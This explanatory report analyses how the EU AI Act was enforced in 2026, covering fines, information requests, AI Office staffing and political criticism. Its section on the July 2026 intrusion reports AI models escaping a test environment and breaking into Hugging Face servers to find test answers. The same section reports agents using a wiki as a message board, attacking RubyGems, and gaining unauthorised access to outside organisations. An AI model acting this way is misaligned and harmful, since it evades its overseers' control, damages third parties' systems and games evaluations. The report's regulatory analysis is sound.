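The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which makes a large difference for companies that grow as fast as AI developers do. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. That puts the same quarter of 2025 at roughly $3.5 billion. If the whole of 2025 ran at that pace, the most the Commission could fine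 OpenAI in 2026 is:

4 × $3.5 billion × 3% = $420 million

For a fine imposed in 2027, four quarters at the 2026 level would raise the maximum to $1.2 billion.

The Future Society estimated in 2023 that complying with a draft of the Act would cost the developer of GPT-4 about €1 million. Avoiding even a 1% chance of a $420 million fine would be worth about $4.2 million to the company, so a cautious legal department may spend several times what the text strictly requires.

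For any provider with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million instead of a percentage of turnover. A company with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of that, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

The Commission can also fine companies that haven't broken any safety rule. According to Cornelißen, it can fine them for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, or for denying access to a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that it can fine a company for refusing to answer.

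For a large provider, losing access to the EU market could cost more than the fine. A company with €6 billion in annual EU sales would lose €500 million for every month that its models were unavailable there. An order to withdraw models from the market is unlikely, but companies cannot prepare for one by setting money aside, as they can for a fine.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, did not change the four duties for models with systemic risk or the date for enforcing them. It mainly gave relief to other companies, by postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

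Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also gave the AI Office more to do. According to the European Commission, the office now enforces the rules for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A company such as OpenAI may find it easier to deal with one regulator for both its model and its chatbot.

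### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. This date comes from Mätzler, who had a professional reason to know it. The news site Forkast gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had been sent requests.

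The requests had two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the safety and security questions. The Commission asked how companies protect their models and the buildings that house them, and in particular how they would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access companies give to external evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

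These questions follow the code more closely than the Act. Article 55 does not mention external evaluators, monitoring after release or theft by an AI model, but the code's safety chapter covers all three. The AI Office can ask any provider these questions because the answers help it judge whether the provider meets the Act's broader duties. So a company that has not signed the code still has to answer questions about the subjects it covers, which fits the prediction that the code would become the benchmark for everyone.

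The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety questions. According to Cornelißen, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the requests had gone mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, likewise said that close dialogue had made requests to some developers unnecessary. Forkast lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but its wrong date makes it a weak source for this too. If Regnier's description is accurate, the first formal burden of enforcement fell mostly on companies that had not been in informal contact with the office, and the leading developers had already answered many of the questions in private.

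Under the Act, the Commission sets a deadline in each request, but news reports on the August requests did not give one. The deadline considerably affects the burden on a company. A company with complete records could answer within days, but one that had to reconstruct its decisions would have to take staff away from other work. The form was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thought rather misleading.

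### How many officials check the answers

The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter warned in July 2025 that the AI Office was too small. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they supported expanding the office's AI Safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also wanted the Commission to pay technical staff more and recruit them faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no law to enforce, had already done.

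A year later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. This is almost certainly the AI Safety unit, for which the drafters wanted 100 staff. A Commission official gave a figure of 38 for the AI safety team in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reported that Virkkunen gave a figure of over 40 in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. All three counts are around two-fifths of what the drafters wanted.

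The figure of 200 is harder to match. The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, but not all of its six teams enforce the Act. The closest equivalent is probably the AI safety team and the regulation and compliance team, which together had 72 members, just over a third of 200. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to these two teams, the total would be only 110.

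Whether the safety team's 38 people are enough depends on how many providers they supervise. The drafters assumed 5 to 15 providers, which would mean between two and eight people for each. If forecasts of model numbers are right and the threshold stays the same, there could be 37 or more providers by the end of 2028, with at most one official for each. The Commission could respond by closely supervising only the leading developers, which would make the rules heavier for them than for other companies with the same legal duties.

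The AI Office is advised by a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It also has help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. Anthropic had volunteered access to Mythos, so ENISA's testing of that model did not use the new powers.

### The July 2026 intrusion

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue*, the models were looking for the answers to a security test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more powerful, unreleased model. The incident involved two of the code's four fixed risks, loss of control and cyber offence.

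OpenAI had signed the code, which gives it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. The code explicitly counts cyberattacks as such breaches. The Act is vaguer, and a break-in at a software platform does not clearly match any of the harms in its definition of a serious incident. A signatory therefore has a clearer duty to report such an attack than a company that refused to sign, such as Meta.

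Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, had said in February that many companies were already complying with much of the code. He later complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. It is unclear whether or when OpenAI also sent a formal incident report on the Hugging Face case. The duty to report had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission would not gain the power to compel answers for another twelve days.

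Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covered the intrusion. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times described the breach as a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report similar ones in future. The exemption is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the unreleased model. OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the incident if only unreleased models had been involved, even though such models may be more dangerous.

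Two later cases made the limits of the duty look even less certain. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission said the company had filed an incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required one. On 11 September researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

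So OpenAI reported what seems to have been the milder incident and not the attack. The different dates or the status of the models involved may explain this. But a company that cannot tell which incidents count must either report too many or risk a fine for reporting too few, and reporting too many adds work that can't be predicted from the code's text. Companies also have to be precise about the measures they plan, according to Regnier, who warned that incident reports "are not just a tick-box".

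By October the AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives the details. The requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and a case in which an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The August requests covered the same subjects, so some of these requests may date from that first round.

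This episode complicates the supporters' claim that the duties are light. OpenAI and Anthropic have the best documented safety practices of the covered developers, so they should find the rules easiest to meet. Yet they were the first developers whose voluntary disclosures the AI Office publicly found inadequate. However, having to answer questions after breaking into someone else's servers is not a burden specific to European law.

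### Criticism of the pace and the Commission's reply

Critics have mostly complained of too little enforcement. Before August, researchers and civil society groups, including SaferAI, urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the AI Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models and to start before a major incident forced it to. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called Europe's response to the July intrusion "silence".

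In the autumn, the Commission's allies joined the criticism. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament who is close to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" it should be and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. The New York Times, also cited by Uuk, blamed shortages of staff and money and fears about competitiveness.

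Regnier, the spokesman, answered such criticism on 11 September by saying that the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper" and that it was high time for providers to get their advanced models under control. He said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. Virkkunen said at a conference that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, although the United States opposed international regulation of AI.

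American pressure gives the Commission a reason to be careful. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Most of the companies under the strictest AI rules are American, so a large fine against one of them could provoke a similar reaction. Because the rules cover few European firms, they are easier to defend within the EU, but they may also be harder to enforce.

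By early December 2026, four months after the enforcement powers took effect, there was no public sign that the Commission had found any model provider in breach of the Act, ordered one to change or restrict a model, or fined one. Four months is short for a regulator that must first gather evidence and hear the company's side. Still, companies have so far faced dialogue and questionnaires. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office's first choices will decide whether providers treat the code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. Many who call the rules light are also asking for firmer enforcement, which would raise companies' compliance costs.
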